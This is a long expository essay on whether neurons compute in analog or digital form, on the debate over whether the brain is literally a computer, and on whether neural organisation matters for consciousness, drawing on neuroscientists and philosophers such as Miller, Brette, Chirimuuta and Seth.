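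The number of layers needed to imitate a neuron depends on what the layers are made of, so the common summary of this result, "one neuron equals a deep network", is too strong. In 2023 Aaron Spieler, Anna Levina and colleagues matched the same simulated neuron with fewer than 10,000 adjustable numbers, where the earlier networks had needed millions. Their model had slowly fading memory values and two stages of nonlinear summing, which is closer to how a dendrite works. Much of the earlier networks' depth was therefore needed because that kind of network suited the task poorly. The neuron is still far more than a threshold unit. Ido Aizenbud, Segev and colleagues reported in 2024 that simulated human neurons are harder to imitate than rat neurons, mainly because of their larger and more branched dendrites and their NMDA receptors.

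Synapses may also be more complicated than the standard model, which gives each one a single learnable number, its strength. A synapse becomes stronger or weaker for a fraction of a second after each spike, so its effect depends on the recent intervals between spikes. Soldado-Magraner, McDowell and colleagues (2026), in *A computational theory of short-term synaptic plasticity*, propose that synapses learn these short-term changes as well. Their theory predicts that the changes do not depend mainly on the types of cell a synapse connects, and the data they examined from mouse and human cortex fit this prediction. In their simulations, synapses with this ability could respond to a chosen interval and count spikes, and networks built from them did better on tasks with complex timing. If they are right, step 3 of Piccinini and Bahar's argument holds even at a single synapse.

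### Waves that add up

A different proposal is that the computation happens in the electrical rhythms of large groups of neurons. Orenstein (2026), in *Cognition and consciousness arise from analog computations, says new theory*, describes a paper in *The Journal of Neuroscience* by the MIT neuroscientists Earl Miller, Scott Brincat and Jefferson Roy. They argue that rewiring synapses is too slow for thoughts that change in a fraction of a second, so something faster must determine which of the brain's stored connections are in use. They propose that waves of activity travelling across the cortex do this.

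The slower waves, at roughly 10 to 30 cycles a second, carry goals and rules. They restrain the faster gamma waves, at 35 to 60 cycles, that accompany incoming sensory information. Miller compares the slow waves to stencils, which determine where on the cortex the sensory content can appear. Closer To Truth's *Miller’s Brain Waves’ Analog Organization of Cortex* summarises the experiments, including one from 2025 in which the slow waves formed patterns across the cortex that changed with the task, and neurons carried less sensory information where those waves were strong. When subjects mistook which condition they were in, the waves reflected the mistake.

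The analog part of the theory is what happens when waves meet. Two waves with amplitudes 3 and 2 add up to a wave whose amplitude depends on the angle φ between their phases:

√(3² + 2² + 2·3·2·cos φ)

If the crests coincide, the result is 5. If one wave is a quarter of a cycle behind, it is about 3.6, and if crests meet troughs, it is 1. Small shifts in timing can therefore produce any value in between. The result varies continuously, so it would be analog by Piccinini and Bahar's definition and most others.

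But adding waves, however many, can't yield XOR or any other function that needs a threshold, so the neurons still have to supply that step. Orenstein's efficiency claim also needs care, because it contrasts waves, which process many calculations in parallel, with digital circuits that work one step at a time. Digital circuits can work in parallel too, and a graphics chip performs thousands of multiplications at once.

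Miller's group thinks the waves themselves affect neurons, partly through their electric fields, an effect called ephaptic coupling. *Traveling waves along the cortical depth reflect structured synaptic inputs* finds that organised synaptic input is a simpler explanation for waves that run through the thickness of the cortex. This input accounts for both the waves and their relationship to firing, whereas the reported influence of electric fields looks too small to explain the large changes in firing rate. These waves would still have a real speed and direction, but they might not affect the neurons. Dugué and Chavane (2025), in *Traveling waves across scales*, argue that similar-looking waves arise in different ways at different scales, though they suspect a shared computation behind them.

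Direct evidence is still missing. Miller told the Picower Institute, the MIT research institute where he works, "This is a theory," and his group plans to look for signatures of analog computation in the waves. In a convincing test, experimenters would set off two waves at a chosen phase difference and check whether the neurons where the waves meet respond in proportion to the predicted sum. The theory would be well supported if firing followed the predicted sums of 5, 3.6 and 1 as the phase shifted, and stopped following them when the experimenters blocked the waves but left the synapses intact.

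### Scope, with and without paper

Piccinini and Bahar think neural computation needs its own mathematical theory. That is reasonable advice about modelling, but it doesn't mean neurons can compute things a Turing machine can't. A Turing machine can compute the voltage formula above, and the usual models of spiking neurons, to any desired accuracy.

Wolfgang Maass proved in 1996 that a fixed network of spiking neurons with exact timing can simulate any Turing machine. The network stores the machine's memory in the time gap between the spikes of two rhythmic neurons, as Siegelmann and Sontag's network stored it in a base-4 fraction. Imprecise timing corrupts this memory, just as noise corrupted the fraction. By Maass and Orponen's theorem, a fixed network is then no more powerful than a finite automaton, whether we call its signals digital, analog or a third kind.

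In 2022, the biologist Antoine Danchin and the neuroscientist André Fenton argued that the mammalian brain is an analog device, and that digital algorithms can repeatedly apply a procedure to its own results in a way that analog ones can't easily match. They speculate that writing brings this ability to the brain. A writer puts discrete symbols on a page, reads them back and acts on them, and over time this might turn the human brain into a slow but genuine Turing machine.

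This is weak as a claim about biological evolution. Writing is about 5,000 years old, or some 200 generations, and until recently most people couldn't read. Learning is a more plausible mechanism, since children who learn to read develop a patch of visual cortex that responds to written words, without any genetic change. Speech also used a small set of distinct sounds long before anyone wrote.

Letters are digits in Piccinini and Scarantino's sense, because a reader can tell an A from a B in almost any handwriting. Someone doing long division on paper is therefore performing a digital computation, whatever kind of signal her neurons use. A person with a pencil and enough paper, like Turing's clerk, is already the slow Turing machine that Danchin and Fenton speculate about. A brain that could do the same without paper would be new, but there is no sign that learning to read produces one.

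### In the laboratory

For a neuroscientist building a model, what the next cell responds to matters more than whether the signal is called digital, analog or a third kind. A rate model replaces each spike train with one number for every 50 milliseconds or so, which works if the receiving cells average over that long but would fail for the finch's breathing muscles. A neuron can be treated as one sum and one threshold if its inputs are scattered over the dendrites, but this is risky if they arrive in clusters. Because one unit of an artificial network does much less than one cortical neuron, the number of units in a network is a poor guide to the number of neurons it could replace.

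Measurements can settle some of the questions philosophers leave open. A common method is to shift each recorded spike at random by 1, 5 or 20 milliseconds and see when the spikes stop predicting the stimulus or the movement. This shows how much an analyst could read from the timing, but not whether the animal reads it. To test that, researchers have to impose patterns with equal numbers of spikes and different timing, as the finch experiment did. To test whether a signal is digital, they can nudge the activity part of the way from one state to another and see whether it returns, as in Inagaki's mice. If it stays where it was put, it is behaving like an analog signal, such as the height of the liquid in a thermometer.

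Explanations also have to become more specific. Saying that a brain area "computes the value of a reward" doesn't specify the signal. On Maley's account, the full claim would be that some quantity, perhaps a firing rate, increases with the reward, and that other neurons use it as a measure of the reward. An experimenter can test the first part by varying the reward and recording the rate, and the second by raising the rate artificially and seeing whether the animal chooses as if the reward were larger.

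## Whether "the brain is a computer" is analogy or fact, from 2016

Neuroscientists who agree about how spikes and dendrites work can still disagree about whether the brain is a computer. Some think it plainly is one, others think the comparison is useful but only a comparison, and a few want to drop it. Much of the dispute is about organisation rather than whether brains compute at all, because it depends on whether anyone can separate the work a brain does from the tissue that does it.

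The psychologist Robert Epstein brought the dispute to a wide audience in 2016 with an essay also carried by History News Network. He argued that people have always compared the mind with the latest technology. Thomas Hobbes explained thinking by small mechanical motions in the 1600s, and Hermann von Helmholtz compared the brain to a telegraph in the mid-1800s. Epstein expected the computer comparison to be abandoned too. A year earlier, the psychologist Gary Marcus had argued in the New York Times article *Face It, Your Brain Is a Computer* that the brain is literally a computer, while acknowledging that nobody knows whether it is digital, analog or a mix.

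The list of discarded comparisons is weaker evidence against the computer comparison than it looks. The telegraph comparison was partly right, since nerves do carry signals over long distances, but they don't carry them as wires do. In 1850 Helmholtz measured the speed of signals in a frog's nerve at about 30 metres a second, far slower than a current in a wire. Later work showed that the signal is slower because a nerve fibre renews it along its length, which a wire does not do. This example suggests asking which parts of the computer comparison fail, and how.

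### How an analogy works

In the 1960s the British philosopher Mary Hesse described how scientists use analogies, such as the comparison of a gas to a crowd of tiny billiard balls. Molecules and balls both move, collide and push on whatever they hit, and Hesse called these shared features the positive analogy. Features that belong to only one, such as the colours of the balls, make up the negative analogy. The neutral analogy consists of features that nobody has checked yet, which give scientists something to test. For example, balls take up room. If molecules do too, a highly compressed gas should shrink less than the simple gas law predicts, and it does.

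The table applies her division to brains and digital computers.

| Feature | Digital computer | Brain | Shared? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Stores values and finds them by address | Stores what it learns, at least partly in synapses | Storage is shared; addresses are not yet known |
| Program | A user can load any program | Nobody can load an arbitrary procedure, though people can follow written instructions | Mostly not |
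| Hardware and software | The same program runs on different chips | Learning changes the tissue itself | No |
| Clock | Clocks set the pace of the circuits | Has rhythms, but no known clock that all neurons share | No, though rhythms may do part of the job |
| Symbols | Strings of 0s and 1s | Spike trains are not strings; groups of neurons may hold something similar | Not yet known |
| Repair | Depends on a factory for new parts | Cells keep replacing their own proteins | No |

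Von Neumann's doubts about precision and Conrad's "disanalogy" both concerned the negative analogy, the features that brains and computers do not share. Such differences do not harm an analogy as long as people remember them.

### A search for Turgenev

The fullest recent exchange took place in 2021 and 2022 in two Frontiers journals, whose editors collected the papers as *Current thoughts on the brain-computer analogy*. In one of them, *The Brain-As-Computer Metaphor*, the logician Martin Davis (2021), the critic of super-Turing networks, describes asking a friend whether she has read anything by Turgenev. She immediately says no. He then asks who sat next to her at dinner the night before, and she remembers the name half an hour later, while they are talking about something else. Davis wonders whether her brain runs a search algorithm, perhaps a fast one for the first question and a slower,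 more methodical one for the second, and how else anyone could imagine it doing this.

Psychologists had tested a version of this idea long before. In 1966 Saul Sternberg had people memorise up to six digits, showed them one digit and timed how quickly they said whether it was in the list. Each extra digit in the list added about 38 milliseconds, whether the answer was yes or no. This fits a program that checks the whole list one item at a time. If it stopped at a match, each extra digit would add only about half as much time to the "yes" answers. But a system that compares all the items at once, but slows down as their number grows, can produce the same times. Davis's friend could not have searched item by item at Sternberg's rate, because at 38 milliseconds a book, someone who had read a thousand books would need 38 seconds to say no.

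Computers don't search long lists that way either, since an index is much faster. Davis got a useful set of candidate mechanisms from the comparison, but his examples don't show that the brain uses any of them, and he did not claim that they do. He had no doubt that someone could build a universal computer out of neurons, but he thought it much less clear that one could evolve.

### Programs, piles of parts and cats

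In February 2022 Blake Richards and Timothy Lillicrap, who both work on neuroscience and artificial intelligence, argued that the two sides of the debate use the word "computer" differently. Most people, they wrote, mean a device like a laptop, which works through instructions in order, and brains are nothing like that. Computer scientists mean "some physical machinery that can in theory compute any computable function", whatever it is made of. Richards and Lillicrap thought that brains are literally computers in this second sense, because a person with pencil and paper can carry out any program, and because artificial neural networks can compute any computable function and real neurons can presumably do the same. They recommended that researchers state which meaning they intend and end the debate.

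Two months later, Romain Brette, a neuroscientist in Paris, replied in *Brains as Computers* (2022), objecting to the words "in theory". He argued that an endless pile of electronic components is not a computer, even though somebody could in theory use it to assemble a circuit for any computable function. The pile would become a computer only with added machinery that builds the right circuit from a user's instructions. For Brette, a computer is a thing people can program, and a program is a set of explicit instructions that fixes in advance what the system will do.

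Brette then looked for something in the brain that fits this description. Synaptic strengths are one candidate, but other parts of the brain also change, so these strengths alone do not determine what it does. Evolution is another, but it selects among random changes and does not write instructions. The brain might also program itself, but a cat can't program itself to play chess, even though an outsider who could rewire its brain at will might make it play. The neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield believed that the brain was literally programmed because he thought a separate mind programmed it, a view few neuroscientists would now share.

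This is a good argument against calling the brain a programmable machine. It does not show that brains do not compute, because a device with one fixed table, such as Turing's machine for printing 0s and 1s, computes without being programmable.

Brette therefore distinguishes "algorithm" from "computation". An algorithm is a sequence of elementary steps. Planets obey laws without carrying out steps, and Brette assumes the same of neurons until someone shows otherwise. The equations that Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published in 1952 describe how a neuron's voltage changes during a spike. A computer solves them in small time steps, but the membrane's voltage changes continuously. Anyone who thinks the brain runs algorithms has to identify its elementary operations.

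He also calls the comparison a double metaphor. The words "computer" and "memory" first described people. Engineers borrowed them for machines, and neuroscientists then borrowed them back to explain people. This history doesn't settle much about whether the brain is a computer, since "memory" now has its own exact meaning in engineering. In *Brains beyond computers*, Brette (2026) extends the criticism to "information" and "prediction", arguing that nobody engineered living things and that this affects how neurons work and interact.

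### Is the quarrel only about words?

Much of the disagreement disappears if we avoid the word "computer". Nobody in the exchange thinks the brain resembles a laptop. Brette grants that an educated person who multiplies by rule is, trivially, a computer, and Richards and Lillicrap agree. Olkowski, in *The brain is not a computer*, objects that the brain is too chemical and too slow for the yes/no logic that supposedly underlies all computation, but analog computers don't use yes/no logic. On the broad definition of computation, by which even a Venus flytrap computes, hardly anyone has reason to deny that brains do.

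The remaining disagreements are about facts. Richards and Lillicrap's appeal to neural networks is a claim about which functions a brain can compute, and it is doubtful for a brain without external memory such as paper. Siegelmann and Sontag's universal network is no longer universal under realistic noise, and the theorem that networks can approximate any continuous function needs a new network for each function. Only experiments, not a definition of "computer", can show whether a brain has some other memory that can grow.

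Brette and his opponents also disagree about whether perceiving and deciding consist of small steps like those a person takes when doing sums. This disagreement isn't just about words, though Sternberg's experiment shows that it is hard to settle from timing alone.

### A simplification mistaken for a discovery

Mazviita Chirimuuta, a philosopher at Edinburgh, thinks it is a mistake either to claim that the brain is literally a computer or to demand that the comparison be dropped. Early in her career she tried to build computational models of cells in the visual system, according to *Why the brain is not a computer* (Cooperrider, 2026), the introduction to a November 2026 podcast interview with her. Her book *The Brain Abstracted* (2024) starts from the premise that the brain is so complex that scientists must simplify it to study it at all. They do this by using mathematics, taking things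 apart and drawing analogies.

The computer analogy divides brain activity into information processing and mere upkeep, so that researchers can ignore the upkeep. Chirimuuta, in *Your Brain Is Like a Computer*, regards this simplification as the analogy's main benefit, but thinks it is a mistake to conclude that the brain itself is divided this way. She also disagrees with Hesse, who held that the features two things share (the "positive analogy") exist in both independently of the observer. Chirimuuta argues that the similarities depend partly on scientists' aims and techniques.

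Her main example is David Marr, whose book *Vision* (1982) distinguished three levels for understanding an information-processing system. The top level is what the system computes and why, the middle is the algorithm, and the bottom is the physical device. Chirimuuta (2022), in *Artifacts and levels of abstraction*, points out that Marr explained the levels with a cash register before he turned to brains. A cash register's levels are clearly separate because its engineers chose addition first, then a method for adding, then the parts.

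The best argument for expecting the same of brains came from the economist Herbert Simon in 1962. He imagined two watchmakers who each build watches of 1,000 parts, and whatever they are assembling falls apart if they are interrupted. One builds the whole watch in a single run. If he has a 1 percent chance of being interrupted each time he adds a part, he finishes about one attempt in 23,000. The other builds stable groups of ten parts and then joins the groups, and he completes a group about nine times in ten. Simon concluded that evolution could produce complicated organisms only out of stable, nearly independent subsystems. If so, scientists could study each subsystem without knowing the details of the rest.

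The arithmetic supports stable intermediate stages, but it doesn't show that the parts stay independent afterwards. Evolution often gives an old part a second job, which ties it to other parts. Chirimuuta cites glial cells, which are very numerous in the brain and do not fire spikes. Researchers long thought these cells only supported and fed neurons, but they now appear to take part in cognition, and nobody has found an easy way to fit them into computational models.

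The philosopher Mark Sprevak accepts most of this but rejects the conclusion. In *Reinterpreting Neurocomputational Models*, he argues that a pocket calculator literally computes, even though "it computes addition" is a simplification, since addition covers all numbers and the calculator handles only those that fit on its display. Programmers also say a machine runs the code they wrote, although a program called a compiler has reordered and rewritten that code for the chip. Nobody calls these descriptions mere analogies, so the fact that a computational model simplifies the brain is no evidence that the brain doesn't compute.

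Chirimuuta replied that people know a calculator computes because they built its parts to match the arithmetic, and that nobody did this for the brain. Sprevak suggested that natural selection could do the matching, since an animal has to solve well-defined problems to survive. In a narrower second reply, Chirimuuta said that her argument concerns digital computers, which people design so that the software does not depend on the hardware, whereas in living things structure and function usually depend on each other. She allowed that brains may be much closer to analog computers, a view similar to Maley's in *How (and Why) to Think that the Brain is Literally a Computer* (2022).

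Sprevak is right that simplifying and computing are compatible. Chirimuuta's remaining doubt is whether function can be separated from tissue, and that doubt has consequences an experimenter can check. In *Book Symposium on The Brain Abstracted*, Haueis reports a further objection from the philosopher Zoe Drayson, that knowledge scientists reach through practical, simplified methods can still be true of the brain.

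### Changing the meaning of "machine"

In *Living Things Are Not (20th Century) Machines* (2021), the roboticist Joshua Bongard and the developmental biologist Michael Levin argue that critics of the comparison have an outdated idea of a machine. They define a machine as a device constructed on rational principles that let people predict its behaviour, to some accuracy, at a chosen scale. By this definition, a machine need not be rigid, efficient or designed in detail by a person. Engineers have produced robots and jet engine parts with programs that generate random designs, keep the best and vary them. The results are often as full of redundant and reused parts as an organism.

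Bongard and Levin concede one difference for now, which is that living things solve problems at many levels at once. If the organs of a tadpole's face start in the wrong places, they can still rearrange themselves into the face of a frog. The parts of today's machines rarely pursue goals of this kind, though Bongard and Levin expect that to change.

Noema's *Living Things Are Not Machines (Also, They Totally Are)* also argues that critics seldom specify whether they mean old machines, today's machines or any that engineers could ever build. The complaint is fair, but it applies to both sides. If "machine" covers anything anyone might ever build, including living tissue, then "organisms are machines" can hardly be false, and it explains very little.

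Chirimuuta objects that a comparison helps when scientists understand one side of it better than the other. People could learn about brains from a cash register because they knew how cash registers worked, but they don't understand large trained networks that well. Von Neumann told neurophysiologists in 1948 that the builders of automata would one day find their creations as baffling as nature. Chirimuuta acknowledges that researchers can delete any unit of a trained network and run the network again, which is impossible in a living brain. They can therefore experiment on a network even when nobody can explain it.

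### What changes in the retina

Chirimuuta's *Interpreting Neurocomputational Models* uses the retina's ganglion cells as its example of the literal reading, as opposed to an analogy or no comparison. Marr held that these cells, which send signals from the eye to the brain, compute a particular mathematical function, the Laplacian of a Gaussian. The function blurs the image slightly and then measures how the brightness at each point differs from the brightness around it.

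A simple version without the blurring adds the brightness of a point's two neighbours and subtracts twice the point's own. Suppose a row of points crosses from shadow into light, with brightness 2, 2, 2, 8, 8, 8. The third point gives 2 + 8 − 4 = 6, and the fourth gives 2 + 8 − 16 = −6. The whole row gives 0, 0, 6, −6, 0, 0, and the edge lies where the sign changes. A cell can't fire at a negative rate, so Marr needed one kind of cell for positive values and another for negative ones. The retina has two such kinds, one that responds to a bright centre and one that responds to a dark centre.

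| If the comparison is | The formula should | A device that follows the same formula |
|---|---|---|
| literal | hold for any image the eye normally meets | could replace the cells without loss to vision |
| an analogy | hold in the conditions it was made for, and fail somewhere outside them | might replace them for some purposes |
| dropped | give way to a model of the cell's currents and chemistry | has no special standing |

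The literal and analogical readings use the same equation, so the original evidence cannot distinguish them. They differ in what they imply about new images. In 2003 Bence Ölveczky, Stephen Baccus and Markus Meister found ganglion cells in salamanders and rabbits that fire when a patch of the scene moves differently from the background and stay nearly silent when everything moves together. Marr's formula cannot produce this response because its output depends only on the light in a small neighbourhood. A defender of the literal reading can reply that these cells compute a different function. That reply is reasonable if the new function predicts responses that nobody has measured yet. If the defender only changes the function after each failure, no result could count against the claim.

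The literal and analogical readings also differ over whether calculation can replace neural tissue, and here the evidence favours the literal one. In 2012 Sheila Nirenberg and Chethan Pandarinath worked with mice whose light-sensing cells had died. They made the surviving ganglion cells respond to light, then stimulated them with pulses calculated from the image, using a formula fitted to recordings from healthy retinas. The mice could then follow a moving pattern with their eyes, so calculation can replace a good deal of tissue at this stage of vision. But the ganglion cells and the rest of the brain were still alive, so the experiment does not show whether calculation could also replace tissue deeper in the brain, where slow chemical signals matter more.

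Dropping the comparison would also deprive researchers of a guide to what to look for. A model of currents and chemistry might predict each cell's firing better than Marr's formula, but it gives them no reason to look for cells later in the pathway that combine these outputs into edges.

### Explaining and redescribing

Brette's example of an empty use of "compute" is the statement that the brain computes the location of a sound. If this only means that people can tell where a sound comes from, it redescribes the ability in technical language. One way to check is to replace "computes" with "perceives" and see whether any predictions are lost.

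In 1948 the psychologist Lloyd Jeffress proposed a mechanism for locating sounds that passes this check. In people, a sound from the right reaches the right ear up to about 0.7 milliseconds before the left. Jeffress imagined a row of neurons that each fire when signals from both ears arrive together. The nerve fibres leading to them differ in length, so if a sound reaches the right ear 0.3 milliseconds early, the signals arrive together at the neuron whose path from the right ear takes 0.3 milliseconds longer than its path from the left. The neuron that fires most therefore indicates the sound's direction.

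Jeffress's model explains the ability to locate sounds because it specifies the signals, the operation and the arrangement of the parts, and each could turn out to be wrong. Catherine Carr and Masakazu Konishi found much the same arrangement in barn owls around 1990. In guinea pigs, David McAlpine and colleagues reported in 2001 that many neurons respond best to delays longer than the animal's head can produce, so these neurons can't form the kind of map Jeffress described. McAlpine's group proposed that the brain instead compares the overall activity of two broad groups of neurons, one on each side. The group could recognise the mismatch because Jeffress's model specified which delays the neurons should prefer.

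## Whether the difference matters for consciousness

Jeffress's row of neurons explains how an owl could tell where a sound comes from, but not whether the owl consciously hears the sound. Following the American philosopher Thomas Nagel, most researchers call a creature conscious if there is something it is like to be it, as there probably is for a bat but not for a stone. The way a system is organised could affect whether it feels anything, even if it adds nothing to the system's scope. Most of the arguments below depend on that possibility.

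### What functionalists need

Computational functionalism is the view that running the right computation is enough for consciousness, whatever the material. According to *Does neural computation feel like something?*, the view therefore assumes that the computation can be separated from the material.

Ordinary computers separate a program from the hardware that runs it. *On Biological and Artificial Consciousness*, by the neuroscientists Milinkovic and Aru, traces this separation to the instruction set, the fixed list of operations available to programmers on a chip. An instruction to add 2 and 3 gives 5 on every chip that has it, however the transistors produce the result. Someone who knows the program and the input can therefore predict the output without knowing any electronics. Functionalists expect the brain to have a similar level, where one could write down the whole procedure and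 then run it in silicon.

*From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026) divides functionalism into three claims. A Turing machine must be able to simulate the relevant activity of the brain, a machine that people could actually build must be able to run the simulation, and the simulation must preserve whatever organisation experience depends on. Arguments about what biological systems can compute bear on the first claim, and arguments about how efficiently they compute bear on the second. Someone could accept both claims and still deny that the simulation would feel anything.

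The best-known argument against that denial is a thought experiment in which a surgeon replaces one of a patient's brain cells with a silicon part that always gives the same outputs for the same inputs. The patient behaves exactly as before, and it seems unlikely that a single cell made the difference between experience and none. The surgeon carries on until the whole brain is silicon. Either the patient's experience disappeared at some point, while the patient went on describing it as vivid, or silicon can support consciousness.

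The neuroscientist Anil Seth's *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* collects several objections to the neuron-replacement story. The philosopher Rosa Cao doubts that the silicon parts could exist. Neurons use nitric oxide, for example, a gas that passes through cell membranes, so a silicon part would have to detect it in an enormous number of places. This is mostly a point about engineering. Ned Block's objection is harder to answer. He thinks the story assumes what it is meant to prove, because if the material matters, the patient's experience would change during the operation whether or not the patient noticed. The story stipulates that the patient's behaviour stays the same, but the conclusion that the experience also stays the same rests on intuition.

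### Spikes, voltages and continuous time

Milinkovic and Aru set out their view, biological computationalism, in *Neuroscience and Biobehavioral Reviews* (online December 2025). They accept that brains compute but think most people have the wrong kind of computation in mind. In Research in Estonia's summary of the theory, *A new theory of biological computation might explain consciousness* (2026), they say that the brain's computation mixes discrete events with continuous processes, has no clean boundaries between levels, and is shaped throughout by the brain's limited energy supply. They conclude that in the brain "the algorithm is the substrate".

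Neurons mix discrete and continuous processes. Spikes are separate events, but the voltages, ion flows and chemicals around them vary continuously, and the spikes and these continuous processes affect each other. Piccinini and Bahar make a related claim, that spike trains are a third kind of signal. Some neurons never spike and pass on a graded voltage instead. In 1996 Rob de Ruyter van Steveninck and Simon Laughlin measured about 1,650 bits a second at a synapse of this kind in a blowfly's eye, several times more than spiking neurons were known to carry. Dendrites produce local spikes that travel both towards the cell body and away from it, and a dendrite's response depends on the order in which inputs arrive. Like Miller's group, Milinkovic points to the influence of electric fields on nearby neurons.

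None of this prevents a digital simulation. The blogger at SelfAwarePatterns argues that rounding does no harm if the error is smaller than the brain's own variation from one occasion to the next, much as Turing argued about the differential analyser. Suppose noise shifts a neuron's voltage by half a millivolt, within a range of 100 millivolts. Rounding to the nearest thousandth of a millivolt takes 17 bits and causes an error at least a thousand times smaller than the noise.

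Milinkovic argues that dendrites also cannot be described step by step, because what they do next depends on more than the moment before. Whether this is true depends on what the description includes. If a neuron's voltage jumps with each incoming spike and then leaks away, the spikes of the last millisecond are not enough to predict whether it will fire. Its present voltage is enough, because it still carries a trace of the earlier spikes. The same method works for a dendrite, though the description would need many more such quantities.

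Simulating continuous processes takes a lot of computation. Suppose a modeller divides each of 10^11 neurons into 1,000 pieces and updates every piece 40,000 times per second of brain activity, with ten operations per update. Simulating one second would then take 4 × 10^19 operations, or roughly half a minute on the largest supercomputers.

A functionalist sees this delay as only an inconvenience, but Milinkovic and Aru see it as a difference in kind, because they think brains compute in physical time. The steps of an algorithm have an order but no duration, a contrast that Seth also draws in Big Think's *How AI is quietly changing what we think the human mind is*. An engineer could pause a program for a year between two steps without changing the computation, but nobody can pause a brain, because its ions keep flowing. So timing changes what is being computed, for anyone who counts duration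 as part of the computation. A functionalist who doesn't count it must accept that a simulation advancing one step a day could have experiences, spread over a very long time. That is hard to believe, but the simulated person would notice nothing odd, because every simulated clock would slow down too.

### Levels that leak

The claim about levels is more interesting, partly because researchers can test it by measurement. Suppose a researcher can see only the total activity of two neurons, X and Y. In one circuit, the activity of both neurons halves at every step, while in another only X's does.

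| Activity of X and Y now | Total now | Next total if both halve | Next total if only X halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 and 2 | 10 | 5 | 6 |
| 2 and 8 | 10 | 5 | 9 |

In the circuit where both halve, the researcher can predict the total's future from the total alone and ignore the separate neurons, much as a programmer ignores transistors. In the other circuit, a total of 10 can lead to 6 or to 9, and the researcher has to look at the neurons to tell which. Lionel Barnett and Seth developed a measure of how far a large-scale pattern's future can be predicted from the pattern alone.

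Milinkovic and his colleagues applied the measure to several states of consciousness. The large and small scales depended on each other more in wakefulness and the lightest stage of sleep than in deep sleep or under the anaesthetics propofol and xenon. Under ketamine, the dependence sometimes stayed the same or rose. This fits the theory fairly well, since people often report vivid experiences after ketamine. But REM sleep, the stage with the most vivid dreams, also scored low, so the measure may track being awake more closely than being conscious. The results also concern rhythms over large parts of the brain, so they are only indirect evidence about ion channels.

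Leaky levels don't prevent simulation either, because a program that tracks X and Y separately gets every total in the table right. They rule out only the simpler simulation that uses the total alone. Of the three features, this is the most damaging for functionalists who hope to extract the mind's program without the cellular detail, because there may be no program at that level to extract. They would have to simulate finer detail, which takes more computation. Computers also have leaky levels, though to a lesser degree. In 2014 Yoongu Kim, Onur Mutlu and colleagues showed that repeatedly reading one row of a memory chip can flip bits in the neighbouring rows.

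### What an energy budget explains

Milinkovic starts his account of the effect of energy with ion channels. Some neurons that don't need to fire fast adjust their potassium channels and do without extra sodium channels, which reduces the energy each spike uses. He thinks saving energy also explains the leaky levels. Keeping levels separate takes energy, as it does in a digital chip, so evolution reused the same processes at several scales.

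He insists that energy determines what the system computes as well as how fast. The explanation of why brains have leaky levels is plausible, but it does not support this further claim. Energy limits may explain why a circuit has the structure it does, but a simulation can copy that structure without being as energy-efficient. The model needs to include energy only where its supply changes from moment to moment, for instance if a neuron's ion pumps slow down when fuel runs short, and energy is then one more variable to track. The blog post *Biological vs Artificial Consciousness* (2025) accepts the other two features but suggests that this one may be incidental to consciousness.

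Milinkovic and Aru think a machine with all three features might be conscious, whatever it is made of. Milinkovic mentions chips modelled on neurons and devices that compute with fluids or fields. He calls the features "at best necessary", so a machine could have all of them and still not be conscious.

### Seth's case for life

Seth holds a stronger view, which he calls biological naturalism, that only living things can be conscious, though perhaps not all of them are. He argued for it at length in his 2025 article and for a wider audience in a prize-winning essay, *The Mythology Of Conscious AI* (Seth, 2026).

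Part of Seth's case rests on what the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton calls mortal computation. Ordinary software outlives any machine that runs it, but only because the hardware keeps correcting errors, which takes energy. If a brain saves this energy, its functions must depend on its particular cells and die with them. Seth gives the example of Adrian Thompson, who configured electronic chips by a kind of artificial evolution. Some of the results depended on where components sat relative to the power supply. Others depended on the temperature of the room, so Thompson tried evolving them in fridges set at different temperatures.

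Thompson's chips show that a function can depend on its material. But the chips were silicon, so this dependence isn't unique to living things, and a detailed enough simulation could include the temperature. Seth discusses a related puzzle from Johannes Kleiner. If only mortal computations produce consciousness, ordinary AI can't be conscious. Yet an ordinary computer could simulate a mortal computation, and on some versions of functionalism a good enough simulation would be conscious too. One solution is to say that the simulation performs a different computation, even when its outputs match. Functionalists then have to decide how similar two computations must be to count as the same.

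Seth's positive case starts from the idea that perception is the brain's best guess about what causes its sensory signals. If the brain predicts a body temperature of 37 degrees and signals from the body indicate 36.4, the brain can revise its guess or make the body shiver until its temperature matches the prediction. Revising the guess makes sense when looking at a cup, but an animal that only revised its guess about its own temperature would freeze. Seth thinks emotions and moods come from predictions that mainly serve to regulate the body, which would explain why they feel good or bad while the sight of a cup mostly doesn't.

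Seth then extends the idea to single cells, which constantly rebuild their own parts and boundaries. He relies on the free energy principle, the proposal that living things persist by minimising a quantity called variational free energy. Under certain assumptions, this quantity amounts to the error in their predictions. The free energy of physics, which a folding protein lowers and metabolism depends on, is defined differently. Seth suggests that the two may in some physical sense be the same, but acknowledges that this is disputed.

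The argument about emotions is good evidence that the body shapes what people feel. It is weaker evidence that only living things feel, because a robot can also predict its battery level and act to maintain it. Seth can answer that the robot doesn't make its own parts, which was Rosen's point about machines, but he still has to explain why making one's own parts should produce experience. He also notes that every known conscious system is alive, but they all contain carbon too, and he doesn't conclude that carbon is necessary.

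In the weak form of Seth's view, consciousness depends on things like electric fields and fine timing, which perhaps only living systems can organise in the right way. In the strong form, which he prefers, it depends on metabolism and self-production themselves. Milinkovic and Aru would consider a non-living device with the right fields, timing and leaky levels a candidate for consciousness, but on Seth's strong view it would have to be alive in some relevant sense.

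### Adding whatever is missing

Functionalists can answer much of this by adding detail. Seth cites a 2023 study by Chaitanya Chintaluri and Tim Vogels, who proposed that some spikes protect a neuron from a build-up of damaging forms of oxygen, so that its signalling and its upkeep are partly the same process. A functionalist can add a variable for oxygen damage to each simulated neuron, and the simulated spikes will then come at the right times. *Can artificial systems become conscious?* responds that a physical difference between a process and its simulation does not by itself show that biology is necessary for consciousness. The blogger who doubted the importance of metabolism also expects that a complete virtual brain would be conscious.

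This defeats arguments that consciousness needs some detail that programs leave out. It doesn't prove functionalism, since simulated spikes don't protect an actual cell, just as a simulated storm doesn't make anyone wet. Seth thinks the actual protection may matter. But the evidence that spikes protect cells is about the cells' survival, and nobody has shown that this protection is related to what the animal feels.

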